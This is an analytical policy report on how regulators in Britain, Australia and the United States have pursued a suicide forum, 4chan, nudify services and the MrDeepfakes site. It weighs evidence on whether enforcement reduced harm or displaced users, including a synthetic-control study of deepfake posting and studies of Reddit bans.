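Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act bars Americans from suing a foreign government or its agencies in American courts unless an exception applies. The companies relied on an exception for commercial activity. The judge rejected this because Ofcom had been acting as a regulator, and private businesses do not ordinarily issue legal demands for risk assessments or fine people who fail to produce them. He also wrote that the companies were trying to use American courts to attack Ofcom rather than to defend themselves.

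The companies may still get to raise their free-speech arguments, because Ofcom will probably have to ask an American court to enforce a British judgment if it wants to collect fines from companies with no assets in Britain. Judge Contreras commented that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and he cited a 1995 case in which a judge rejected a British judgment on free-speech grounds. American courts are also not always obliged to enforce a foreign penalty, even one that raises no constitutional problem.

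Ofcom welcomed the dismissal and said it could keep carrying out its duties under British law. Preston Byrne, who represents 4chan, thinks the judge's comments matter more than the result. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), he argues that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America and has now admitted it. As evidence of the admission, he cites Dawes, who told the Commons committee that if foreign courts try to get in the way, there will come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

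Byrne is an advocate for one of the parties, and he claims more than his sources support. Dawes was describing what Ofcom would do if foreign courts refused to help, and none had yet refused. The judge's comments on enforcement were not needed for his decision, so they do not bind other courts, and he assumed that 4chan's arguments were correct when he discussed the Constitution. Byrne's forecast is still plausible. Ofcom would be asking an American judge to make an American website pay a foreign regulator's penalty, and the ruling gives it little encouragement to try. Ofcom would face the same difficulty in collecting the £950,000 that the suicide forum's provider owes, because the provider is also in the United States.

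If 4chan remains open to British users and in breach of the Act, Ofcom can ask a British court to order British internet providers to block it, without an American judge's agreement. Byrne expects that Ofcom may do so, and writes that his client has "already priced that in". 4chan remains exposed to such an order because it openly refuses to comply, whereas the suicide forum has escaped one by geoblocking British users. Both a court-ordered block and geoblocking would shut out most British visitors but leave the site online for the rest of the world.

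Open refusal seems to be uncommon. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has targeted about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that American sites are free to ignore British law, although his count may leave out companies that ignore Ofcom's letters without publicly refusing through a lawyer.

### The bills to shield American sites

Byrne and others want Congress to change the rule that defeated 4chan's lawsuit. In October 2026, the GRANITE Act was before both the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act was before the House. Byrne says either bill would end immunity for foreign regulators he regards as censors and let Americans who receive their orders sue them in federal court. Judge Contreras had pointed out that Congress could, within constitutional limits, expose foreign governments to lawsuits, but had so far chosen not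 to.

The bills could weaken Ofcom's position even before it tried to collect a fine. An American operator that receives an information notice can now comply, geoblock or refuse, and geoblocking is often the easiest way to end the matter. If the operator could sue Ofcom instead, it would have less reason to block British visitors. Ofcom might then send fewer notices to American companies and rely more on British courts and internet providers. That would affect the suicide forum as well as 4chan, because the forum's geoblock lasts only as long as its operator chooses to keep it.

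### Where the users went

Ofcom's enforcement record shows that several harmful services withdrew from Britain because of Ofcom, but it provides very little evidence about the people who used them. Ofcom has not published the counts needed to work out what share of the services' British activity ended and what share moved.

Ofcom says the suicide forum's geoblock shuts out the "vast majority" of UK users. This refers to how many people in Britain the geoblock can keep out, which mostly depends on how many use a VPN. Committed members are the likeliest to use one, so the forum could lose nearly all its potential British audience and still keep a good part of its regular British membership. Ofcom's statement therefore can't replace counts of visits before and after July 2025.

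The mirror site is the closest thing to direct evidence of displacement in this case. It gave British visitors another way into the same community after the operator had closed the first. But nobody has reported how many people used it, so it shows only that British visitors could still reach the community.

National figures on VPN use are even less helpful. Linklaters reports that use rose sharply in July 2025, when many pornography sites introduced age checks, and that Ofcom says it later fell back to its earlier level. The forum's geoblock also began that July, but the national total is too large to show whether a few thousand members installed a VPN to reach the forum or gave up.

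Deaths would be the most important measure, but they are among the hardest to use. The more than 130 deaths that a charity has linked with the forum are a cumulative total, so researchers cannot use the figure to compare annual rates before and after the geoblock. It also does not show how many of those people would have survived without the forum. Inquests take time, so a coroner may not establish until much later whether someone who died in 2026 had been using the forum.

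Ofcom's leaders seem to recognise the problem. Sir Ian Cheshire, its chair, told MPs in October that success was not "a scorecard of how many days we have had in court" but whether more people were better looked after (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He complained that the whole sector had plenty of anecdotes, and said Ofcom needed to share some metrics. Ofcom is well placed to collect them. It could, for example, use information notices to ask search engines how often people in Britain search for the forum and its most likely replacements, and compare the months before and after the geoblock.

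## What happened to the nudify services pursued in Australia?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, eSafety took action over seven nudify services. Six stopped serving Australians, at least for a time, and the operator of the seventh promised to comply. Three of the six have since returned under a new owner and now check users' ages. Adults can apparently still use them to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.

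### How a nudify service finds customers

A nudify service is usually a business that runs an AI image generator behind a website or phone app. A customer finds it through a search engine, app store or advertisement, signs in, uploads a photograph of someone and gets back a fake nude. When eSafety began enforcement, it warned that this takes only one photograph and a few seconds. The sites it was pursuing were free to enter, but it cited expert estimates that such services make tens of millions of dollars worldwide, so some customers evidently pay.

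A regulator can interfere at each of these steps, because search engines, app stores and payment firms can refuse to serve a company selling fake nudes. The company loses sales when new customers cannot find or pay it. In Australia it also risked a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, though such penalties are hard to collect abroad. A volunteer forum depends less on these firms, since its regular members already know the address and it may take no money. Its owner may also run it out of conviction.

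A commercial operator should therefore give way more easily than a committed forum owner. Its customers may also switch more quickly, since someone who wants a fake nude can get it from any rival that works. Forum members have friends, a reputation and an archive of old posts, which a new site can't immediately replace.

### The first three services leave and return

On 8 September 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that it had formally warned a UK-based technology company. It said the company had broken an Australian industry standard by letting people use its services to make child sexual exploitation material. The regulator withheld the company's name to avoid promoting it. The company ran two of the world's most visited nudify websites, which drew about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and school students had used both to make sexual images of their classmates. This use was foreseeable,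 since the company had advertised a "schoolgirl" option and the ability to undress "any girl".

In the 18 months before the warning, eSafety received more than twice as many reports from people under 18 about digitally altered intimate images as in the previous seven years. Four in five of the recent reports concerned girls or women.

About eleven weeks after the warning, the company blocked Australians from three services, as Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) reported on 27 November. The suicide forum's operator took about as long to put up its first, incomplete geoblock in Britain. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, expected the withdrawal to have "a tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who fell victim. eSafety said the three services received about 100,000 Australian visits a month, but this figure is only a rough guide, because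 in September eSafety had given the same number for visitors to two services.

By May 2026 the three services had relaunched in Australia with a new owner and mandatory age assurance, according to eSafety (2026). Australians had therefore lost access for about six months at most. eSafety did not say when the services relaunched, who the new owner was or why the previous owner sold them. The new owner evidently thought they were still worth running in Australia, even with age checks and regulatory scrutiny.

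### Three more withdrawals

New industry codes on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026, requiring AI services that can produce sexually explicit images to keep out users under 18. eSafety soon approached another popular nudify provider, based in Argentina, and got no reply. In May it issued a direction to comply, a formal order that gave the provider 14 days to introduce age assurance. This was eSafety's first enforcement action for systemic non-compliance with the new codes.

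The provider had ignored the informal approach but responded to the order. On 26 June, eSafety announced that the service and two associated ones had withdrawn (MLex, *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says*, 2026). Their landing pages would stay visible in Australia with the content blurred, but Australians could no longer log in. According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudify’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, the services intended to stay offline until they had age assurance. They too may therefore return.

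Some of this provider's customers may have come from the services that withdrew in November. In May eSafety reported that Australian traffic to the provider's main service had risen sharply over six months, to nearly 40,000 visits a month in March 2026. The figure was 50,000 by the June announcement, which appears to concern the same service. The rise overlapped with the closure of the UK-based company's three services to Australians, but eSafety did not link the two.

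If the three services lost all 100,000 of their monthly visits, at most about 40% of that traffic moved to this one rival, which had 40,000 visits in March. Reaching 40% would require all of the rival's visits to have come from the three services' former customers. The real share would be lower, because the rival already had some Australian visitors before its traffic rose. The share that moved to all destinations combined could be higher, since other nudify services may have gained customers too.

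The rival's traffic may also have grown for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Demand for nudify services may have been rising anyway, as the increase in children's reports before September 2025 suggests, or the rival may have advertised more. Monthly figures would help to distinguish these explanations from displacement. They would suggest displacement if the rival's traffic jumped in the weeks after the November withdrawal, but not if it had been growing steadily since well before then.

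### The claim about the seven most used services

In June, eSafety announced that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had "either withdrawn access, or taken measures to comply". The three groups of services it described add up to seven only if they include one whose operator had only promised to comply within three weeks. That operator had received its own direction in early June.

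| Services | Australian visits a month before action | Position in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three run by the UK-based company | About 100,000 | Open again under a new owner, with age assurance |
| One subject to the May direction | 50,000 | Australians cannot log in |
| Two associated with it | Not published | Australians cannot log in |
| One subject to the June direction | Not published | Promised to comply |

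Only three of the seven services were therefore closed to Australian adults at the time of the announcement. The claim is still fair as a statement about compliance, except for the seventh service, because the codes let operators either use age assurance or leave Australia. It is much weaker as evidence that Australians were making fewer sexual deepfakes.

eSafety also said that people had previously visited the seven services "hundreds of thousands of times a month". The published figures come to about 150,000. The remaining three services may well account for the difference, but eSafety gave no separate numbers for them.

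It is also unclear when these were the seven most used services. The list combines services popular in late 2025 with others eSafety pursued in mid-2026, after the first group had left and come back. Whenever a leading service withdraws, a smaller one moves up the ranking, so a regulator could act against the top seven every year while total use stayed the same.

eSafety's announcements contain no traffic figures for the seven from after they withdrew or added age checks, no count of visits to smaller rivals and no independent check. eSafety keeps the names secret so as not to lead potential offenders to the services. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes it hard for outsiders to test the claim. eSafety could avoid the problem by publishing total Australian visits to all the nudify sites it knows of, month by month, without naming any.

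Reports from children would measure the harm more directly, and eSafety already collects them. The announcements of May and June 2026 did not update the figures from the previous September, so they cannot show whether Inman Grant's prediction came true. Even an updated count would need careful interpretation, because publicity about enforcement may encourage more victims to come forward.

### Whom age assurance protects

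Age assurance checks the age of the person using the service, not the person in the photograph. This suits the school cases, where the offenders were also children. A 14-year-old who would have made a fake nude of a classmate on impulse now has to get past a check or find another service, and some will not bother.

Age assurance does not stop an adult from uploading a picture of a colleague or a former girlfriend. An adult could also upload a picture of a child unless the service blocked such pictures separately. eSafety mentioned "additional safety measures" at the three relaunched services but specified only age assurance.

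Inman Grant called age assurance "by no means a silver bullet" in June, and said that nudify services had "absolutely no positive use case". If she is right about that, a nudify service that admits only adults is a poor result. It counted as compliance because the codes on age-restricted material were written to protect children and gave her no power to ban the service for adults.

### The new nudify notices

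The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it would legislate to ban nudify services. The Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026 followed, and its first powers are now in force, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. These powers let eSafety issue notices about apps and websites predominantly designed or used to generate fake nude images.

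Section 86B of the Australian Government's September draft of the bill would let eSafety issue a notice ordering an app store to remove an app, or a search engine to remove links to a website, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the app or website meets the test. eSafety could also order either of them to remove advertising for the service, information about it or access to it. The company would have 24 hours to comply unless eSafety allowed longer, and anyone entitled to challenge the notice could do so at the Administrative Review Tribunal.

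The draft's test makes no exception for services that check ages. If the final Act kept that wording, the three relaunched services could disappear from Australian search results however well they kept children out. That would give some protection to adult women, whom the age-restricted material codes had left unprotected.

The notices would also suit a market in which new services quickly replace old ones. In the earlier cases, eSafety threatened removal from search results only after an operator missed its deadline. Under the draft, it could act against a new service as soon as it had evidence of the service's purpose, without waiting for a foreign operator to answer its letters.

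But the draft's notices go to app stores and search engines, not to the nudify company, so they would make a website harder to find without closing it. Customers who already had the website's address could keep using it. A general image generator would also fall outside the test if only a minority of its users made fake nudes with it, and some customers could switch to one.

Telecompaper describes the powers in force as "removal and blocking notices", which sounds broader than the draft. The phrase may refer only to the draft's requirement that search engines and app stores remove access. But Parliament changed the bill before passing it. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported that, to win the Greens' support, the governing Labor party added a right for users to sue platforms. The draft is therefore a good guide to how the notices were meant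 to work, but the final wording may differ.

Other parts of the draft deal with images that people have already made and shared. If eSafety has ordered the removal of an intimate image, it could also order a search engine to stop linking to it, which would help when the site hosting the image ignores the order. For bullying and abusive posts, eSafety could issue a new removal notice when someone reposts the material within six months, even if it has been cropped or posted as a screenshot, without requiring another complaint to the service first. This directly addresses one kind of displacement, although eSafety or the victim would still have to find the new copy.

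Under the draft, these powers would take effect the day after the Act receives royal assent. The wider duty of care would follow a year later, replacing the industry codes and standards that eSafety used against all seven services. It would partly preserve those rules by requiring age checks where children risk seeing pornography.

### The censorship dispute

Most opposition to the Act concerned the general duty to prevent harm. Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap told a Senate inquiry that platforms would remove too much content to avoid liability (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). Free speech groups objected that the regulator would have too much power to decide what was harmful. According to one of Google's senior executives, minors might lose access to Gmail because of the requirement to check ages.

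The conservative opposition raised similar concerns. The Liberal Party of Australia warned in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft would give politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech" and had inadequate safeguards for journalism. Information Age reported that Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm".

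Inman Grant replied that she had seen no sign in the previous two years that companies were removing too much. She thought they were trying to show users as much as possible regardless of harm. When content was removed unnecessarily, she believed the cause was usually automated moderation without human checks rather than pressure from regulators. She was open to a narrower definition of harmful content, which she thought would make the law easier to enforce.

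Her evidence does not fully answer the companies, because those two years came before the new duty and its much larger fines. Platforms may well become more cautious when a mistake can cost them 5% of their global revenue. The companies would benefit from lighter regulation, but small British forums closed rather than face the UK's duties, which suggests that fear of liability can remove lawful speech.

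Some critics thought the draft covered too little. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) commented that the draft's idea of a safe online environment was narrow and unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or freedom of expression.

These objections are much weaker against the nudify notices. Whether posts about politics or religion are harmful is a matter of opinion, but eSafety can usually tell from a nudify service's advertising what the service is for. General image tools that many people use to make fake nudes would be harder cases, because eSafety would have to show that this was their predominant use.

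### A penalty against one man

eSafety can also pursue the people who post the images. In September 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of Australian women, as announced in eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*.

A court penalty of A$343,500 gives the offender reason to stop posting such images on any site, whereas customers of a nudify service that withdraws can look for another. The penalty might also deter others who hear of the case, if they think eSafety could identify them.

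However, a court case deals with one person at a time, and an anonymous user abroad may be impossible to find or fine. Such a large penalty would also be inappropriate for a 14-year-old who has made a fake nude of a classmate. When a fine is unsuitable, eSafety can use its remedial powers to require an offender to take particular steps.

eSafety has to pursue removal of the pictures separately from the penalty. It reports a success rate of up to 98% in removing material in image-based abuse cases, but that rate does not cover images that victims never report or copies that nobody has found.

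## Did sexual deepfake activity fall when its largest forum closed?

Researchers have found no sign that sexual deepfake activity fell when the largest forum for it, MrDeepfakes, closed in May 2025. The site closed a week after the US Congress passed a law against publishing sexual deepfakes. Over the next five months, deepfake posts or requests increased on three other sites relative to other pornography there. Some of the increase may have come from former MrDeepfakes users. But on one site, the increase was several times MrDeepfakes' average recorded output and began while MrDeepfakes was still open.

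### The closure and the new law

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned a forum for sexual deepfakes. It combined a video site with a forum where members requested and sold deepfakes and taught each other to make them. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) called it the largest open community of its kind in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. When they collected its public records in late 2023, it held nearly 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, and the videos had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, but 14% of the most frequent targets fell far below the site's own threshold for fame, and one buyer commissioned a video of someone he described as his partner.

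Mr. Deepfakes had more than 650,000 users and two billion views by the time it closed, according to *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* (Patriquin, 2025). The closure notice appeared on Sunday 4 May (CBS News, *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*). "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently," the operators wrote (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). They added that they had lost data and would not relaunch.

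The operators did not name the provider or explain why it had left. The new law is one possible reason. Journalists had also been investigating the forum, and within days of the closure they named a hospital pharmacist in Ontario as the man behind the site. The closure did not directly affect most British users, because the site had blocked visitors from the UK since April 2024.

The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. The Senate had approved it in February, and President Trump had said he would sign it, so its enactment on 19 May was expected. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes. For a fake image of an adult, the offence requires that the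 image is not a matter of public concern and that the person posting it intends to cause harm or does cause it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The penalty is up to two years in prison, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026).

The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty covers services that mainly provide a public forum for users' content, but not internet providers, email services or sites that mostly publish their own material, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2025). Platforms did not have to comply until 19 May 2026. The next day, Newsroom America reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.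 That June, the Justice Department used the Act to seize a site's domain names for the first time.

In the summer of 2025, people who posted deepfakes faced a new criminal offence, but nobody was yet making websites remove the images. The UK's illegal-content duties had taken effect in March.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three sites that remained open. They collected posts from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. Two are large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. The third is 4chan, the image board that Ofcom has fined. They studied one 4chan board, where users ask others to find, identify or generate sexual images.

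Because these sites were changing anyway, the researchers estimated the counterfactual with a synthetic control. For Website A, it worked as follows:

1. They counted weekly posts in the subforum for deepfakes, which is the "treated" series because the law and the closure should affect it most.
2. They made the same counts for the site's other pornographic subforums, known as donors, which these events should have affected much less.
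3. They gave each donor a weight, so that the weighted average of all the donors matched the deepfake subforum as closely as possible before 28 April.
4. They kept those weights fixed and calculated the same average for the weeks after 28 April. This gave the number of posts to expect if nothing had happened.
5. They subtracted the expected posts from the actual ones.

In symbols, the expected number of posts in week $t$ is

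$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

where $Y_{jt}$ is the number of posts in donor subforum $j$ that week and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose that, all winter, 70% of one donor's posts plus 30% of another's matched the deepfake subforum. If that mixture gives 1,000 posts for a week in June and the deepfake subforum actually has 1,700, the gap is 700. Using donors from the same site helps, because an outage or a seasonal dip in visitors should affect them as well.

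The two lines would diverge somewhat even without an intervention. To judge whether a gap was unusual, the researchers ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis as if each donor had been the treated subforum. For every subforum, they divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means that a subforum followed its synthetic version closely before the vote and then diverged from it.

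The p-value is the treated subforum's rank on this ratio divided by the number of subforums in the test. If the treated subforum ranks first of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. With only ten subforums, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.100, however large the gap.

### Posting on the three sites

Six of the seven measures were above their synthetic controls on average after the vote, and five of those six ranked first in their placebo tests:

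| Weekly measure | Average gap after the House vote | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
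| Website B, celebrities: posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months, so the term includes returning users as well as newcomers.

4chan's gap is the largest in absolute terms, but its request board is also by far the busiest of the places studied, averaging around 10,000 posts a week over the whole study. The gap is about a third of usual volume for 4chan, about half for Website A's deepfake subforum, and 11% for Website B's AI-generated category.

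Two of the results on Website B were null. Posts in the "fakes" category kept to their expected path, and posts tagged "celebrities" fell below theirs, but not by enough to stand out from the placebo tests. "Fakes" is for images altered to look like someone else, so it is closer to the harm that the Act addresses than "AI-generated", which takes anything made with AI and can include pictures of people who do not exist. Some users may also have switched their tags from "celebrities" to "AI-generated", which would lower the first category and raise the second without any change in what they posted.

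The researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that opened threads on 4chan's request board and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of the women in these requests seemed to be private individuals, and users often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

The 4chan result is still weaker than the others. Its p-value of 0.100 is the lowest possible with nine donor boards, so the test could not have met the usual 0.05 standard. An incident also took the whole site offline from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the House vote. Posting on the request board and the donor boards did not return to its earlier trend until about 19 May, so the request board's rapid rise in early May could be partly a recovery from the outage.

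### Website A began to rise too early

Posting on Website A began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March and was clearly higher by mid-April. MrDeepfakes was still open then, so its closure cannot have caused this part of the rise.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested an earlier starting date, 16 March, which they give as the deadline for complying with the UK Act. The average gap barely changed, at 762.7 posts and 102.7 newly active contributors a week. But the ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79.1 to 634.9 for posts, because Website A matched the synthetic control much more closely in the weeks before the new date, which means something had changed on the site well before the House vote.

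They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Both are possible, but it is not obvious why either law would lead people to post more deepfakes. Users might have been leaving other sites they expected to close or tighten their rules. Civitai, a popular model hub, changed its content policy on 23 April, but that was more than a month after the rise began.

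The deepfake subforum may also have outgrown its synthetic control at least partly because it was already growing faster than its neighbours. It had fewer posts than the control in November and December 2024, then overtook it in spring and stayed ahead. Of the 104,418 posts in the subforum's history, 75,297 date from the study period. A weighted average of older, steadier subforums will tend to fall behind one growing that fast, regardless of what Congress does.

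The placebo tests cannot rule this out, because they show that the deepfake subforum behaved differently from the others but not why. Most of the donor subforums contain real photographs and videos, so anything that increased only AI-made pornography would look like an effect of the law or the closure.

The Act may also have affected the donor subforums, since it covers real intimate images as well as fakes. If it discouraged posting in some of them, the synthetic control would be too low and the gap too large.

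### Could MrDeepfakes users account for the rise?

Even setting the timing aside, the rise looks too large to consist only of posts that would otherwise have gone to MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list 48,734 posts for MrDeepfakes, citing Han and colleagues. Spread over the seven years that the site existed, that would be about 134 posts a week. But the records end in November 2023, less than six years after it opened, so the average is nearer 160:

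$$\frac{48{,}734 \text{ posts}}{300 \text{ weeks}} \approx 162 \text{ posts a week}, \qquad \frac{737.1}{162} \approx 4.5$$

Website A's weekly rise was therefore about four and a half times MrDeepfakes' average output, which would be a displacement share of about 450% from that site alone.

However, MrDeepfakes grew a lot over the period that average covers. It was fairly quiet until 2021, and public requests for videos then more than tripled. Even if all its recorded posts had come after the start of 2021, the average would be about 330 a week, less than half of Website A's rise. Its output would have had to more than double from that level by 2025 for relocation to explain the whole rise. That can't be ruled out, because nobody has published upload figures for the site's last 18 months.

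The comparison also depends on what counts as a post. Han and colleagues counted 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts. Including both gives an average of about 290 a week, which lowers Website A's rise to two and a half times the average. A post on Website A may contain only a still image, which takes less work to make than a video. Former MrDeepfakes members may also have reposted videos they had saved, which would create a burst of posts without any new deepfakes.

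The number of people involved supports the same conclusion. On MrDeepfakes, 657 users had uploaded more than 95% of the videos. Website A gained about 111 extra newly active contributors a week, or roughly 2,550 over 23 weeks, though someone who stopped for two months and came back would count twice. If all 657 had moved to Website A, they would make up only about a quarter of that total. Most of the others would have to be people who had watched videos on MrDeepfakes without uploading much, or who had never used it.

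### Displacement, publicity or better tools

Displacement is still a plausible cause of some of the rise. Hundreds of thousands of people lost a site they used, and Website A was a natural replacement because its deepfake subforum is also meant for well-known people. 4chan is a poorer match because someone who went to MrDeepfakes for videos of actresses has no obvious reason to start asking strangers to make fake nudes of a coworker.

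Publicity could have brought in new people. National news outlets covered the closure, and the Act had been in the news for months. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that activity on technical forums jumped after the media covered DeepNude, an early nudify app. But interest in a news story usually fades, and posting on all three sites stayed high for months. Publicity would explain the rise only if many of the curious visitors became regular contributors.

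The third candidate, better and easier AI tools, fits the early rise on Website A best. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Civitai also lets users offer rewards for content they want, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that a growing share of these requests were sexual. If deepfakes were getting easier to make, posting would have risen that year even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

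Better tools would also explain why Website B's AI-generated category grew while its "fakes" category did not. They do not explain as well why Website B's rise came only after the House vote. Posts in its AI-generated category dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed sharply until mid-July. That delay also does not fit a rush of people who lost their usual site in early May.

These causes could easily have worked together, but they have different implications for policy. If former users moved, the closure achieved less than it seemed to. If publicity attracted newcomers, the closure caused some of the new activity, and total harm could have gone up. If the tools were responsible, the rise is not evidence against closing the site, and posting might have grown even faster had MrDeepfakes stayed open.

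Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data do not support their conclusion that regulatory pressure "primarily displaced activity across platforms", or their claim that the Act's passage caused the increases on Website B and 4chan. They did not follow any individual from one site to another, and they treated the House vote and the closure as a single event. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the vote, the closure and the British duties.

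### The missing audience

These figures count posts and contributors, not viewers. MrDeepfakes' total views rose from about 1.5 billion in November 2023 to about two billion in May 2025, or very roughly six million a week. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the site's videos and forums were no longer available. Nobody has measured how much of that viewing continued elsewhere.

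Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think the audience probably grew by even more than the number of contributors suggests, but it is also quite possible that fewer people now see deepfakes even though more people post them. MrDeepfakes had been the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, and anyone could watch its videos. Website A hides its deepfake subforum from people who have not registered, and casual viewers may not bother to register.

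The study could also have missed activity that moved to places it did not cover. About a quarter of the video descriptions on MrDeepfakes invited viewers to make contact privately, often through Telegram and Discord, so some members already had another way to trade. Medeiros and colleagues counted 282,154 comments in a deepfake community on a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. That is about 12,000 a week, more than the request board's average. Their count began after the closure, so it cannot show whether the community had grown.

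### What the evidence supports, and what would settle the rest

At most, the study shows that the closure and the Act's passage did not visibly reduce deepfake posting on three surviving sites. None of the seven measures fell by an unusual amount, and five rose unusually fast compared with other pornography on the same site. This is good evidence that losing their best-known site, with a criminal law on the way, did not deter deepfake posters in general. The study does not show how many people moved, or whether the total number of deepfakes rose or fell.

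Some of the data needed to count the people who moved already exist. Han and colleagues collected about 611,000 public profiles from MrDeepfakes and 292 Bitcoin addresses that uploaders used for donations. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have usernames from Websites A and B. Matching the two sets would give a minimum count, since many people will have changed their usernames. It would also show whether the people matched arrived in the weeks after 4 May or were already using both sites. Researchers could do this without identifying anyone.

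AI-made pornography of invented people would be a better comparison group for testing the effect of AI tools, because it is made with the same tools but the Act does not cover it and MrDeepfakes did not specialise in it. If it grew as fast as deepfakes of real people over the same months, better tools would probably account for most of the rise. If deepfakes of real people began to grow faster only after the closure, displacement or publicity would be more likely. To distinguish these, researchers could check whether the new contributors had been active on MrDeepfakes and whether their numbers rose and fell with news coverage.

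Researchers can now test the Act more fairly than they could in 2025. They could compare posting before and after the removal duty began on 19 May 2026, or before and after the domain seizures that June, when American authorities took down a site with hundreds of thousands of fake images and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The FTC also invites victims to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and those reports could show which sites ignore the duty. Website A may well be one of them, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that it had no formal process for removing content and did not appear to honour requests.

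## Do bans and takedowns elsewhere shrink communities or move them?

Most of the bans and takedowns that researchers have studied drove away many of the community's members. Activity usually fell by less than membership, and sometimes recovered completely. The studies cover hate forums, conspiracy theorists, a social network and illegal markets. Some followed the same people from one site to another, which nobody has yet done for MrDeepfakes.

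### Bans inside Reddit and Facebook

In June 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit (user-run forum) where more than 150,000 subscribers mocked overweight people. That August it banned a racist subreddit with over 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) paired about 25,500 members of the two forums with Reddit users who had not posted in either but whose accounts were similar in age, popularity and posting volume.

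After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, against 10% of the comparison group. The gap was smaller for the racist forum, at 19% against 16%, although its members also deleted their accounts more often. Among those who stayed, use of the hate words typical of the two forums fell by 81% to 91% relative to the comparison group. Many became more active in other subreddits, but hate speech there did not rise significantly.

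These percentages exaggerate how much people changed. The figures from before the ban include posts in the banned forums, where members had written most of their abuse, so closing the forums would have cut the count even if nobody wrote differently elsewhere. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) make this criticism in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, their study of a larger ban. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits at once, and they avoided the problem by counting only what members wrote outside those subreddits. Members' use of slurs fell by about 20%, and the result held in comparisons with other people in the same discussions. The most active members also wrote 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit.

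The 20% figure is better evidence that people changed their behaviour, but neither study had data on what they wrote on other sites. Di Lizia and Shevchenko interpret the extra comments as a sign that few people switched to other platforms. That is plausible, although someone can comment more on Reddit and also join another site.

Some of the people banned in 2015 did go elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, an unmoderated copy of Reddit, and concluded that the ban had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) later estimated that only 4% of the forum's members left Reddit for Voat, while 65% stayed on Reddit and never joined Voat. These estimates rest on the assumptions that an unusual surge of new Voat accounts came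 from the banned forum and that the same username on both sites meant the same person.

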